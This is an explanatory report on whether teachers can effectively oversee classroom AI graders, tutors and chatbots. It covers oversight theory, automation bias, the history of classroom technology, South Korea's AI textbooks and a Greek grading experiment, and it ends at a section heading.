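# Can Teachers Provide Meaningful Human Oversight of AI in Classrooms?

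## What human oversight of classroom AI asks of a teacher

Human oversight of an AI system is a person's ability to notice that the system is going wrong, judge the problem correctly and change the outcome. In schools that person is usually the classroom teacher, who is rarely an AI specialist. Most of these systems run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that produces text. Some draft lesson plans, worksheets and letters home. An AI grader proposes or assigns a mark for student work, often using a rubric (a list of marking criteria). An AI tutor is a chatbot set up to help a student work through a task. Schools and vendors often respond to worries about such tools by saying that a teacher will check them. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk.

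People usually describe human oversight of classroom AI as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews or approves the AI's output. A school can set this up by adding an "approve" button, but that doesn't guarantee oversight, because the person may not review the output well.

### A day's worth of checking

In this hypothetical example, an ordinary teacher has a class of 26. Before school, she asks a chatbot for a lesson on the causes of the First World War and gets a plan, a timeline and a quiz. In third period, her students work with an AI tutor on their laptops, so 26 conversations run at once while she walks round the room. In the evening, she opens an AI grader that has proposed a mark out of ten and a paragraph of feedback for each of 26 essays, and she has to approve or change each mark and paragraph.

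Some parts of this day are more common than others. In *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, Brenan (2026) reports for the polling firm Gallup that 59% of US school educators used AI tools in the previous school year. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* gives late-2025 figures for England from the survey service Teacher Tapp. Among teachers who had used AI for schoolwork, 54% had used it for lesson planning and 46% for marking, but only 11% for delivering lessons. The third-period scene is therefore the least typical of teachers' own use, though students may open a chatbot without their teacher.

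Three kinds of problem can arise during the day, and each takes different knowledge to detect. The AI may make an error, such as a wrong date in the timeline or a score of 5 for an essay that should get an 8 under the rubric. Someone who knows the subject can find such errors by reading the output. A student may misuse the AI, for instance by having it write the essay. The resulting text can be faultless, and the evidence is then in how it was produced. The AI may also have a harmful influence on a student, for example by encouraging a false belief or answering badly when the student mentions self-harm. This influence may not be visible in any single message, and a teacher might recognise it only by knowing the student and reading several weeks of conversation.

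When the teacher checks also matters. In prior review, she checks output before a student receives it. This works well for the lesson plan, a single document that can wait until she has read it, but badly for the tutor. If each of 26 students gets one reply a minute, she has a little over two seconds per reply. In live supervision, she checks while students are using the AI. She can step in at once, but while she reads one screen she can't read the other 25. In later review, she works from records afterwards, with time to reread and to see patterns across weeks. The students have already read the output by then, so she can only change what happens next.

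### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to give a general account of when human oversight is effective, a word they use as a synonym for "meaningful". They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions.

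Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The teacher has it over the essay marks if she can overwrite a 5 with an 8 and the 8 reaches the gradebook. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options" that only seem to give influence, such as a broken stop button. A classroom equivalent would be a "report this answer" button under a tutor's reply when the reply stays on the student's screen and nobody reads the reports. In third period the teacher does have causal power, because she can close a laptop, but she can use it only after the student has read the message.

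Epistemic access requires a person to know enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. The teacher checking the essays has the student's text, the rubric and her own experience of marking, but she probably doesn't know where this particular grader tends to fail, for example whether it undermarks short answers. Schools seldom fill such gaps. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, describes a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers from February and March 2026. Only 18% had received formal guidance of any kind on using AI for their work. On grading and feedback, 58% had received no guidance, formal or informal, and on one-on-one instruction or tutoring, 69% had received none. These figures are an indirect measure, because even a written policy might not cover a grader's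 weak spots, but they suggest that most teachers have to discover those weak spots for themselves.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. They give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. A teacher is in much the same position when she checks the twenty-second essay of the evening after 21 acceptable marks. Conscientiousness helps her pay attention, but exhaustion makes it harder, and changing her timetable may help more than relying on her character.

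A conflict of roles makes the last condition, fitting intentions, harder for teachers to meet than it looks, even though most of them presumably want fair marks and safe students. The teacher started using the AI grader to free up some of her evening, and every mark she reopens takes up part of that time. Knowing that she may have to explain a mark could make her more careful, but if the school requires a written reason for every change and none for an approval, she may let doubtful marks stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that good design may not stop a reviewer with conflicting interests, but that motivating and satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely.

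Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as meeting the first three conditions. On their account, a teacher who lacked the power, the knowledge or the attention to stop a bad output was therefore not responsible for stopping it, whatever the school's policy says. She may be responsible for agreeing to watch 26 conversations when she knew she couldn't, though the case for this is weaker if the school gave her no choice. The conditions also come in degrees. The account deliberately leaves open how much of each is enough in a given setting, and only evidence about how reviewers perform can settle that question.

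### Automation bias, anchoring and algorithm aversion

Much of the early evidence came from aviation. Investigators had traced many accidents to human error, and the industry responded by automating more of flying, including the detection of faults. In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, studied the people left to monitor the machines. They used the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output, or miss its errors, because a machine produced it. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, distinguishes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or even despite evidence against it.

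Skitka gave 80 undergraduates a simulated flying task. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button at certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid were worse at catching the unannounced events, missing an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct readings were on the screen. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was usually right.

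A second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, tested some obvious remedies. Adding a second person to watch the instruments made no significant difference, nor did telling participants that they must verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Teaching them about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under the normal training to 2.59, but did not reduce omission errors. A school policy that only tells teachers to check everything looks much like the instruction that failed. The comparison is imperfect, because the participants were undergraduates using a joystick and had a gauge that was always right, which a teacher marking essays does not. But Skitka notes that a parallel simulator study with professional pilots found the same bias in two-person crews.

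Anchoring is the tendency to keep one's judgment close to a number or draft one has already seen, whatever its source. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated it by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

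An AI's proposed 5 out of 10 can hold down a teacher's mark through both anchoring and automation bias, and watching her will not show which is at work. To separate them, a researcher has to keep the 5 and change only who is said to have proposed it, as *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did with Greek teachers. The 5's effect when it is attributed to a colleague is anchoring, and any additional effect when it is attributed to an AI is automation bias. The distinction matters in practice because teaching people to distrust machines would not reduce ordinary anchoring. Sterz and colleagues mention that reviewers could counter anchoring by making up their own minds before they see the system's output. For the teacher, that means marking the essay herself first, which uses up most of the time the AI grader was supposed to save.

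Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is as good as a person's or better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named it and illustrated it with a driver who shrugs off having picked a slow detour but loses confidence in a GPS that makes the same mistake. In three of the paper's five studies, participants used data from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. They then chose whether a human forecaster or a statistical model would determine their cash bonus. The human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's. Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than participants who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

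Those participants had to choose one forecaster for a whole round, whereas a teacher can accept some marks and change others. Still, a teacher might react in a similar way. If she notices that the grader gave the best essay in the class a 4, she might override sound marks the next week. A teacher who showed automation bias early in the term may therefore show algorithm aversion later.

### The arithmetic of checking

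Both tendencies do damage, and a simple formula shows how much. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors, and spoils a share *f* of its correct outputs by changing them to something wrong. After the review, the correct outputs are the ones that were right and survived, *a*(1 − *f*), plus the ones that were wrong and got repaired, (1 − *a*)*c*. Added together and rearranged:

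final accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*

Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 marks right, and a teacher who checks them corrects 40% of the wrong marks but spoils 5% of the right ones. She fixes 40 marks and spoils 45, which leaves 895 correct. Her checking has lowered accuracy slightly, from 90% to 89.5%. Although she is eight times as likely to fix a given wrong mark as to spoil a given right one, accuracy falls because there are nine times as many right marks to spoil.

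Checking raises accuracy only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), a threshold that rises steeply as the AI improves. In the table, the teacher stays the same, with *c* = 0.40 and *f* = 0.05, and only the AI changes. The last column gives the share of errors she would have to correct to break even while still spoiling 5% of the good outputs.

| AI accuracy before review | Accuracy after review | Share of errors to correct to break even |
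|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.785 | 12% |
| 0.80 | 0.840 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.895 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 0.9225 | 95% |

In practice, *c* and *f* change with *a*. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational to pay attention to other things. A teacher may well check a better grader less carefully, which lowers *c*. Automation bias also lowers *f*, because a teacher who leaves the AI's grades alone doesn't spoil correct ones. Algorithm aversion raises *f*. Anchoring tends to lower *c* less visibly. For example, a teacher might see that a 5 is too low and raise it to a 6 when the essay deserved an 8.

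The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is tolerable for marks but wrong for some other outputs. If a tutor's message could hurt a student, blocking it may be worth losing many harmless ones. If one missed error is *w* times as bad as one spoiled output, checking is worthwhile, leaving aside the teacher's time, when *w*(1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*. In the example with 1,000 marks, any *w* above 1.125 is enough, so a reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy can still do more good than harm.

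Oversight still takes a teacher's time. Brenan reports that 64% of US educators who used AI said it freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) describes a UK poll in which half of teachers said AI had cut their workload, a third said it had cut their hours, and one in ten said it had added work. Among the English teachers in Wespieser's data who had never used AI, 35% believed it would save no time because its outputs need checking. Surveys like these cannot show how carefully the satisfied users checked those outputs, and a teacher using an AI grader saves the most time by approving everything.

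Vendors and schools can easily measure the acceptance rate, the share of AI outputs that a reviewer passes on unchanged, but it does not show how many of those outputs were correct. If two teachers each review 1,000 marks from an AI grader that is right 90% of the time, and each changes 100, both have an acceptance rate of 90%. One teacher could correct all 100 errors and end with 100% accuracy, while the other could change 100 correct marks to wrong ones, miss every error and end with 80% accuracy.

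Often a checker only has to raise a flag, as when a teacher suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay, or when software scans students' conversations for signs of danger. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong and may miss them because of a poor display, too little time or too little training. Performance on such a task has two measures, the hit rate (the share of real problems that the checker flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound items that the checker flags). These rates limit the shares in the accuracy formula. For example, a teacher who notices half of the wrong marks and corrects four-fifths of those has a *c* of 0.40.

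The chance that a flag is right depends on how common real problems are, as well as on the checker's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 student conversations contain something serious, and that a checker has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 16 of the 20 serious conversations and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. A teacher who works through all 65 flags will find about three false alarms for every real problem, and her review will not include the four serious conversations that the checker missed. If the school sets the checker to flag more readily, it may catch some of those four, but the teacher will have more harmless conversations to read.

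## How teachers took up earlier classroom technology, from film to South Korea's AI textbooks

The calculations about checking depend on someone doing it. Whether busy teachers will do so depends partly on how teachers use new classroom technology in general. There is about a century of evidence on this, much of it from people trying to explain why the technology went unused.

### Film, radio, television and the first computers

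*Teachers and Machines* (Cuban, 1986) is the best-known account, written by Larry Cuban, a Stanford University historian of education and former schoolteacher. It covers the use of film, radio, television and the desktop computer in American classrooms from the 1920s on. Cuban traces the enthusiasm for all of them to the same wish, that students would learn more while teachers put in the same effort or less. He attributes this wish to "educators (but not necessarily teachers)".

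Thomas Edison expected film to make schoolbooks obsolete, and an Ohio enthusiast named Aughinbaugh, quoted in Education Week (1999), recommended motion pictures, saying they saved time and labour by sparing pupils the mechanics of reading. But by the 1950s, Cuban wrote in Education Week (1996), film and radio each had a few serious users among teachers and "a sea of nonusers". Television reached classrooms in that decade, and within twenty years it too had few serious users. Computers were also little used at first. A commentary in Education Week (1992) reported that students who used computers at school averaged a little over an hour a week, or 4% of teaching time, and that some students never used one. In the 11th grade, academic classes seldom used computers, and when they did, the lesson was often about computers.

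The overhead projector and the mimeograph, two simpler machines, did catch on. The mimeograph was a duplicator that let teachers print their own worksheets or copy pages from books. Cuban's explanation is that teachers choose their tools, but within tight limits. They have to keep a room full of students in order and cover a syllabus in fixed class periods, so they adopt tools that ease one of these problems and pass over those that add to them. An overhead projector could stay in the classroom and be used like a blackboard, while showing a film meant finding a suitable reel and a working projector and giving up most of a lesson.

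*Media in the Classroom*, a rival history, puts more of the blame on the poor quality of the films and broadcasts, which it argues researchers have neglected as a reason for failure. The two accounts can both be true, but they imply different things about how teachers check classroom material. If teachers rejected educational radio because the programmes were bad, they were judging content, which is what schools now ask them to do with AI. But if they rejected it because the broadcasts came at the wrong hour, they would have rejected accurate programmes too.

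### Access without use

*High Access and Low Use of Technologies in High School Classrooms* (Cuban, Kirkpatrick and Peck, 2001) examined two well-equipped high schools in California's Silicon Valley in the late 1990s, using lesson observations and interviews with teachers, students and administrators. Most teachers used computers in class occasionally or not at all, and those who did use them mostly taught as they had before. Teachers with their own classroom computers used them chiefly to prepare for class. Schools had long been able to blame low use on a shortage of equipment, but that does not explain the low use at these two schools. The study cannot supply a national rate, and the hardware was that of its time.

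David Cohen, another education researcher, had described a related problem a decade earlier, in a classroom without computers. His 1990 article *A Revolution in One Classroom* is about a California primary teacher he called Mrs. Oublier. The state wanted teachers to move from drilling arithmetic to helping children understand mathematics. Mrs. Oublier welcomed the change and believed she had transformed her teaching. When Cohen observed her lessons, he saw that she had taken up the new activities, including objects to handle, small groups and estimation exercises. But she taught as though mathematics were a fixed set of right answers, and the children had little chance to explain their reasoning. Cohen did not think her lazy or insincere. She had changed a great deal by her own standards, and she did not know enough mathematics to see what was missing.

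The case concerns a curriculum and a single teacher, so it doesn't show how common the gap is. It does bear on how far to trust surveys. A teacher may sincerely report that she reviews everything the chatbot writes when she actually skims it. Finding this out would require watching her, or planting errors and counting how many she finds.

In 1999 Peggy Ertmer, who studied educational technology at Purdue University, sorted such obstacles into two kinds. First-order barriers are external to the teacher, such as too few machines, too little time, no training and no technical support. Second-order barriers are the teacher's own beliefs about teaching and computers, and habits she may never have put into words. Money can remove the first kind without changing the second. Ertmer and colleagues later studied twelve teachers with a reputation for using technology well and found that their classroom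 practice closely matched their beliefs about teaching. Because these teachers were chosen for their success, the study can't show directly what holds others back.

Teachers face both first-order (external) and second-order (internal) barriers to checking AI. External barriers include a lack of time and a lack of access to students' chat records. Seeing marking as a clerical chore is an internal barrier, and a teacher who sees it that way may not read more closely even if she has more time.

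### Resistance or good sense

Promoters of classroom machines have usually blamed their limited use on teachers' resistance to change. A group of historians wrote in Education Week (1985) that past and present promoters mixed optimism about the machine with disdain for the traditional teacher. Another explanation is that teachers respond sensibly to crowded rooms, short hours and equipment that breaks down. If so, a school should expect teachers to need a good reason to oversee AI, rather than persuasion to overcome stubbornness.

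Teachers adopted the mimeograph and the overhead projector, so they did not simply dislike machines. A defender of the view that teachers are conservative can reply that both machines suited old-fashioned teaching, and that teachers were conservative about how they taught but not about equipment. That is a much narrower claim than the usual one, but it is consistent with the evidence from Silicon Valley and the case of Mrs. Oublier. It also fits the surveys behind an overview in Education Week (2015), in which teachers were far more likely to use technology to make their own jobs easier than to change how they taught.

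Cuban also compared schoolteachers with his own colleagues at Stanford. The professors had money, equipment, technical help and two decades of access, and they did not have a schoolteacher's timetable. Yet he reported in Education Week (1997) that fewer than 10% of the faculty taught with the new technologies he was describing. He concluded that teachers who question classroom machines are not unreasonable resisters. That seems right as far as it goes, since Stanford is unlikely to have hired only people who dislike technology. But the comparison also counts against the simplest version of the good-sense explanation. If large classes and scarce resources fully explained why schoolteachers made little use of the machines, the professors should have used them far more. Something that both groups share must be part of the explanation, perhaps the job of keeping a roomful of people on one line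 of thought for an hour, or perhaps a belief about what teaching is.

Teachers also had reason to doubt the advice. In the early 1980s, corporate leaders urged high schools to make students "computer literate", meaning able to write programs in BASIC (Education Week, 1999). Experts later recommended other things, so a teacher could reasonably wait to see which advice would last.

On balance, the older evidence suggests that teachers used good sense in deciding whether to adopt new tools. Time, trouble and reliability do much to explain that decision, but a teacher's beliefs, which are among Ertmer's inner barriers, explain more of how she then uses a tool.

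### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea later tried out these ideas on a national scale. In January 2023 its education ministry announced that AI digital textbooks would enter schools in 2025. The ministry's June 2023 plan, *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안(안)* (2023) (roughly, "Plan for introducing AI digital textbooks"), describes software that works out what each student knows, recommends material at that level and includes an AI tutor for students and an "AI assistant teacher" for teachers. The ministry wrote that rethinking the teacher's role mattered most if the country was to avoid repeating the disappointments of earlier technologies. It also reported that in 2022 only 8.7% of high school students, 13.1% of older primary pupils and 15.2% of middle school students had logged in to the digital textbooks that schools already had.

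The new role involved a good deal of monitoring. Under the ministry's plan, the software would collect test results, study time, patterns of right and wrong answers, skipped topics and signs of interest, and show the teacher an analysis on a dashboard. Teachers were to watch their students' progress and emotions, and to offer counselling when a student's participation or interest changed unusually. A mock-up of the teacher's screen shows that a girl's score on English reading exercises has fallen by 15 percentage points in a month. The software suggests that the cause is a weak vocabulary for travel and food and a poor grasp of infinitives, and recommends fifteen vocabulary questions and a video. The teacher can add comments in a box underneath.

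To find out whether the diagnosis is right, the teacher would have to go back through the girl's answers, and do the same for every other student who got a diagnosis that week. Under the same plan, AI was to save teachers time on preparing lessons and recording assessments.

The ministry did plan for errors in the textbooks. A correction would pass from the publisher to expert reviewers, then to the ministry for approval and back to the publisher. From 2025, a panel of about 880 serving teachers, generally ten per textbook, would monitor the textbooks in use. Ordinary teachers could rearrange and add content for their own classes, but they could not correct an error for everyone themselves.

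According to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025), the ministry put $760 million over three years into training teachers to use digital technology. It aimed to reach all teachers by 2025, the year the AI textbooks launched, and also provided 1,200 "digital tutors" to support schools.

The timetable for everything else was short. Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection* summarises the findings that state auditors published in December 2025. The ministry decided on the textbooks in seven internal meetings and ran no pilot. It held 22 meetings with others around the time it announced the basic plan, but never asked the teachers, students and parents who would use the textbooks whether or when to introduce them, or whether to make them compulsory. It invited publishers to submit textbooks in August 2023 but didn't give them key technical standards until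 that December, so some had to redesign their systems.

Politics then disrupted the launch. In November 2024 the ministry was still sending out instructions for compulsory adoption. Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Downgrades AI Textbooks to 'Educational Materials'* reported that the National Assembly passed a first bill on 26 December demoting the textbooks to "educational materials". The acting president vetoed it. In January 2025 the ministry let schools decide for one year whether to use the textbooks. They arrived that March for mathematics, English and computer science, in grades 3 and 4 of primary school and the first years of middle and high school. The Korea Herald reported that 33% of schools had signed up. Those schools would need another week or two to register the textbooks and enter timetables before anyone could use them.

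Students, teachers and parents soon complained of factual mistakes, technical failures, privacy risks and extra work, according to the news site Rest of World. A high school student on Jeju Island said that technical problems had delayed all his classes and that the lessons did not match his level. Lee Hyun-joon, who teaches high school mathematics, said he found it hard to monitor students' progress with the books in class, which the dashboard was meant to make easy. But Kim Cha-myung, a primary teacher near Seoul, said the textbooks saved him time and helped struggling pupils, and he blamed the problems on the rush to introduce them. Nobody in these accounts counted the errors, so they cannot show how accurate the textbooks were.

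There is better evidence on use.

| Measure | When | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools signed up | Launch, March 2025 | 33% | The Korea Herald |
| Schools signed up | First semester of 2025 | 37% | Rest of World |
| Students in those schools who never logged in | March to May 2025 | 60% | Asia Business Daily |
| Students in those schools who used the textbooks on more than ten days | March to May 2025 | 8.1% | Asia Business Daily |
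| Surveyed teachers who were still using them | July 2025 | 14.5% | Asia Business Daily |
| Schools signed up | Second semester of 2025 | 19% | Rest of World |

March to May has roughly 60 school days, or twelve school weeks, so a student could pass the mark of "more than ten days" by logging in slightly less than once a week. Fewer than one in twelve students did, even though their schools had opted in. The auditors also surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers at schools that had opted in, and 85.5% had either never used the textbooks or had stopped. In high schools, only 5.4% were still using them. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that the product was a paper textbook in digital form and brought no great benefit. Cuban could have predicted this complaint, since it concerns what teachers get in return for using the technology.

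A school's decision to opt in doesn't show what each of its teachers would have chosen, and the survey result combines people who tried the textbooks with people who never opened them. Pupils may also have their own reasons for not using software. In two randomised trials described in Stanford SCALE's *Study*, US school districts set aside at least two half-hour sessions a week for about 350 primary pupils to work with an AI reading tutor, but the pupils still used it very little.

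On 1 August 2025, three days before the decisive vote in the Assembly, Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025) reported a survey by the Korea Textbook Association and the publishers in which more than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful. This finding is compatible with the audit, because teachers who found the textbooks useless had mostly stopped using them actively. Choi and Kim's *초등교사의 AI 디지털 교과서 사용의도에 미치는 요인에 관한 연구* surveyed primary teachers in and around Seoul and found that the expected benefit to their work was the strongest predictor of whether they intended to use the textbooks, ahead of expected ease, other people's views and the support available. The study measured intention rather than classroom use, but its result is consistent with the auditors' 53%.

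On 4 August 2025 the Assembly passed a new bill (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes bill to switch AI-driven textbooks into 'education materials'*, 2025). The law limits the word "textbook" to printed books and e-books. *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025) quotes a computer science teacher who said that without textbook status, schools could not get the funds for subscriptions. By autumn the number of schools using the AI textbooks had roughly halved, to 2,095. The government had by then spent more than 1.2 trillion won (about $850 million), and the publishers had spent about 800 billion won.

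The industry has not recovered. 박 (2026) reported in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*, a Korean trade press article from late November, that the companies involved had laid off developers and other staff and that a bill to support educational technology had stalled. Visang Education, a textbook publisher, cut its research spending by 37.3% in the first nine months of the year, even though its sales and profits rose. A school that still uses an AI textbook may therefore find that the company that made it has fewer staff to correct it.

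The episode doesn't show whether Korean teachers would have caught a false diagnosis on the dashboard, because most of them never got as far as reading one. It does help with the older dispute. In September 2026, Financial News' *6 out of 10 teachers use generative AI* (2026) described a survey of 1,659 Korean teachers by the country's curriculum institute. It found that 62.9% were using generative AI in their classes and assessments, rising to 70.5% in high schools, where teachers had been especially quick to abandon the AI textbooks if they used them at all. The two surveys asked different questions of different people more than a year apart, and chatbots improved in between. Still, it is hard to conclude from 5.4% and 70.5% that these teachers were afraid of AI.

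### The repair work teachers expect

*When AI Breaks, Teachers Repair* (Yin, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2026) examines how teachers see the work of checking classroom AI. It draws on eight focus groups with 26 school teachers in the US Midwest, held between July and November 2025. Each group met for about 90 minutes. For 40 of those minutes, teachers wrote up cases in which a classroom AI tool had gone wrong or might do so, using cards that explained how each type of tool works, and then they discussed the cases together. The researchers call teachers' responses to such failures "repair", which means explaining, overriding or setting aside what the system produced so that the lesson still makes sense.

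Most of the cases describe what teachers said they expected to happen. Yin and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they observed no lessons. The exceptions are the accounts of feedback tools and tutoring software, in which many teachers drew on tools they had used.

Teachers in the study described automated feedback that marked synonyms as wrong, penalised creative answers and contradicted what they had told the class. Students came to them confused about whom to believe. One teacher described going back to each student to explain which comments to ignore. Another said automated feedback created more work, since "I'm correcting the AI's feedback too". Teachers also said that tutoring software rewarded activity on the screen, so students learned to look busy.

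The forecasts mostly concern software that labels students. Teachers expected dashboards to mark quiet children as disengaged and a lack of eye contact as inattention, though in some cultures it is a sign of respect. They expected alerts about poor attendance to make trouble at home look like a discipline problem. They planned to treat such alerts as provisional and to trust their own observation first. One teacher wanted to get to know her students before seeing any profile of them, which is the remedy Sterz and colleagues mention for anchoring.

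Teachers might not be able to carry out these plans, however. One said that she would have to find out what really happened after every alert, which would take time away from students. Several expected administrators to press them to use whatever the district had paid for. One imagined a principal noticing that the system flagged more students in her classes than in others and questioning her classroom management. A teacher in that position has a motive to dismiss flags whether or not they are right. Yin and colleagues argue that schools hold teachers responsible for what the AI does but give them no real say in which tools to buy or how to use them. They recommend including teachers in purchasing decisions and protecting them from being evaluated by indicators they have not endorsed.

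The study has an important weakness as evidence about human oversight. When a teacher and a system disagree about a student, the focus groups provide only the teacher's side. "I know they're doing fine," one teacher said of students whom the software had flagged as at risk. The teacher may have been right, but teachers also miss things, and a student who seems fine in one class may have stopped handing in work for three other teachers. Repair of a correct warning is an error, the *f* in the accuracy formula, and one cannot tell from a transcript which repairs helped and which did harm.

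### What the record predicts about checking

If teachers keep only the tools that are worth the effort, they will probably also stop checking AI output when checking takes more effort than it is worth.

If the teacher with 26 essays and an AI grader needs four minutes to check each essay properly, checking them all takes 104 minutes. If the grader gets 90% of marks right and she corrects 40% of its errors, she can expect to fix about one mark, or one for every 100 minutes of checking. With a grader that is right 70% of the time, she would fix about three, at 33 minutes each. With one that is right 95% of the time, each fix would take 200 minutes. Each correction therefore takes longer as the grader improves, and these estimates leave out any correct marks she changes to wrong ones. She also works later for a benefit that goes to the student, who gets a fairer mark.

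A teacher won't do this calculation, but she will notice that she has agreed with the AI twenty times in a row. So checking will probably decline first where there are many outputs, few errors and nobody to complain about the ones she misses. It will probably last longer where she has to deal with those errors herself, as did the teachers whose students arrived confused by contradictory feedback. It would count against this prediction if teachers read the hundredth output as carefully as the first without being required to. One possible test is how often teachers edit AI-written feedback.

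The history also suggests where AI will do its damage. For decades, teachers screened out poor classroom tools by not using them again. If a film snapped or software froze in front of thirty students, the teacher left the machine in the cupboard next time. Nonuse was a crude form of oversight, but it met one of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set, since the teacher had the power to end the problem and used it. She didn't need to know why the tool had failed. The Korean teachers who gave up on the AI textbooks exercised the same power, whatever their reasons. Nonuse no doubt kept out good tools too, and it depended far more on whether a lesson ran smoothly than on whether its content was true.

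A teacher who uses a chatbot privately at her desk never puts it to that test. OECD (2026) observes that, unlike earlier educational technology, generative AI is often free to use and largely outside the control of institutions. Her principal doesn't have to buy it, and she can replace a bad draft before her class sees it. In Wespieser's figures for England, teachers use AI far more for planning and marking than for delivering lessons. Cuban and his colleagues found much the same division with desktop computers.

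The mimeograph was also a desk tool and did little harm, but it copied what a teacher had written or chosen, whereas an LLM composes the worksheet itself. If the worksheet has the wrong date for the assassination at Sarajevo, the lesson will still run smoothly and 26 students will write the date down. Desk tools are therefore likely to spread according to how much time they save, with little regard to their accuracy, leaving the teacher's own reading as the only check for errors before the worksheet reaches the class. Algorithm aversion could work against this, since a teacher who notices a bad mistake may stop using the chatbot altogether, but she has to notice the mistake first.

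## Correcting a wrong grade: an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers

A teacher who notices a wrong mark still has to overrule it. The Greek experiment mentioned earlier, published in PNAS Nexus in June 2026, made a wrong mark about as easy to notice as possible and measured how much teachers changed it.

### A wrong mark with the answer beside it

Goulas and colleagues recruited 1,339 serving teachers through school mailing lists, regional school boards and professional forums. Their online survey took a median of about seven minutes, and they gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. Every teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, with five answers and a mark of 5 out of 10 already on it. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right.

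In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the 5 was three points below the 8 the work deserved. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the 5 was three points above the deserved 2. The survey software randomly chose which version each teacher saw and whether they were told that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grading system. In fact, the researchers had set the 5 themselves and had checked with ChatGPT that AI graders make mistakes of this kind.

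Each teacher then entered their own mark. The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between that mark and the fair one. A teacher who left a harsh 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1.

Because the checklist gave these teachers all the knowledge they needed, ignorance can't explain any errors they left uncorrected. They also had the power to change the mark, so they met two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. But the checklist also makes the experiment artificial, since a teacher with 26 essays has no such list. Goulas and colleagues accept that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely on the AI more or judge more independently.

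### A small effect of the label

| Version | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they believed an AI, rather than a colleague, had proposed it. The raw difference is 0.20 of a point. Adjusting for subject and county raises it to 0.26, and also adjusting for teacher characteristics such as age, experience and education raises it to 0.30. The paper gets its headline figure of 22% by dividing 0.30 by the gap from the fair mark among teachers who believed a colleague had proposed the 5. The raw difference would give about 14%. Adjustment is normal in a randomised trial, and the three estimates are well within one another's margins of error,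 but the figure reported in the press is based on the largest.

When the 5 was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference. It may still have had an effect, since the interval is wide enough to include one as large as the effect for harsh marks. In a test that pooled all the teachers, the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

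The finding depends entirely on separating harsh errors from lenient ones. Goulas and Megalokonomou registered the trial before it began (*Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, 2024). They planned for 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, and intended to measure how close teachers' marks came to the first grader's. The public part of the registration doesn't mention harsh and lenient errors, though the non-public part may. Averaging the harsh and lenient versions gives a gap of about 1.66 under the colleague label and 1.70 under the AI label, a difference of 0.04 of a point, or about 0.1 with the paper's adjustments.

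### The larger effect may be the 5 itself

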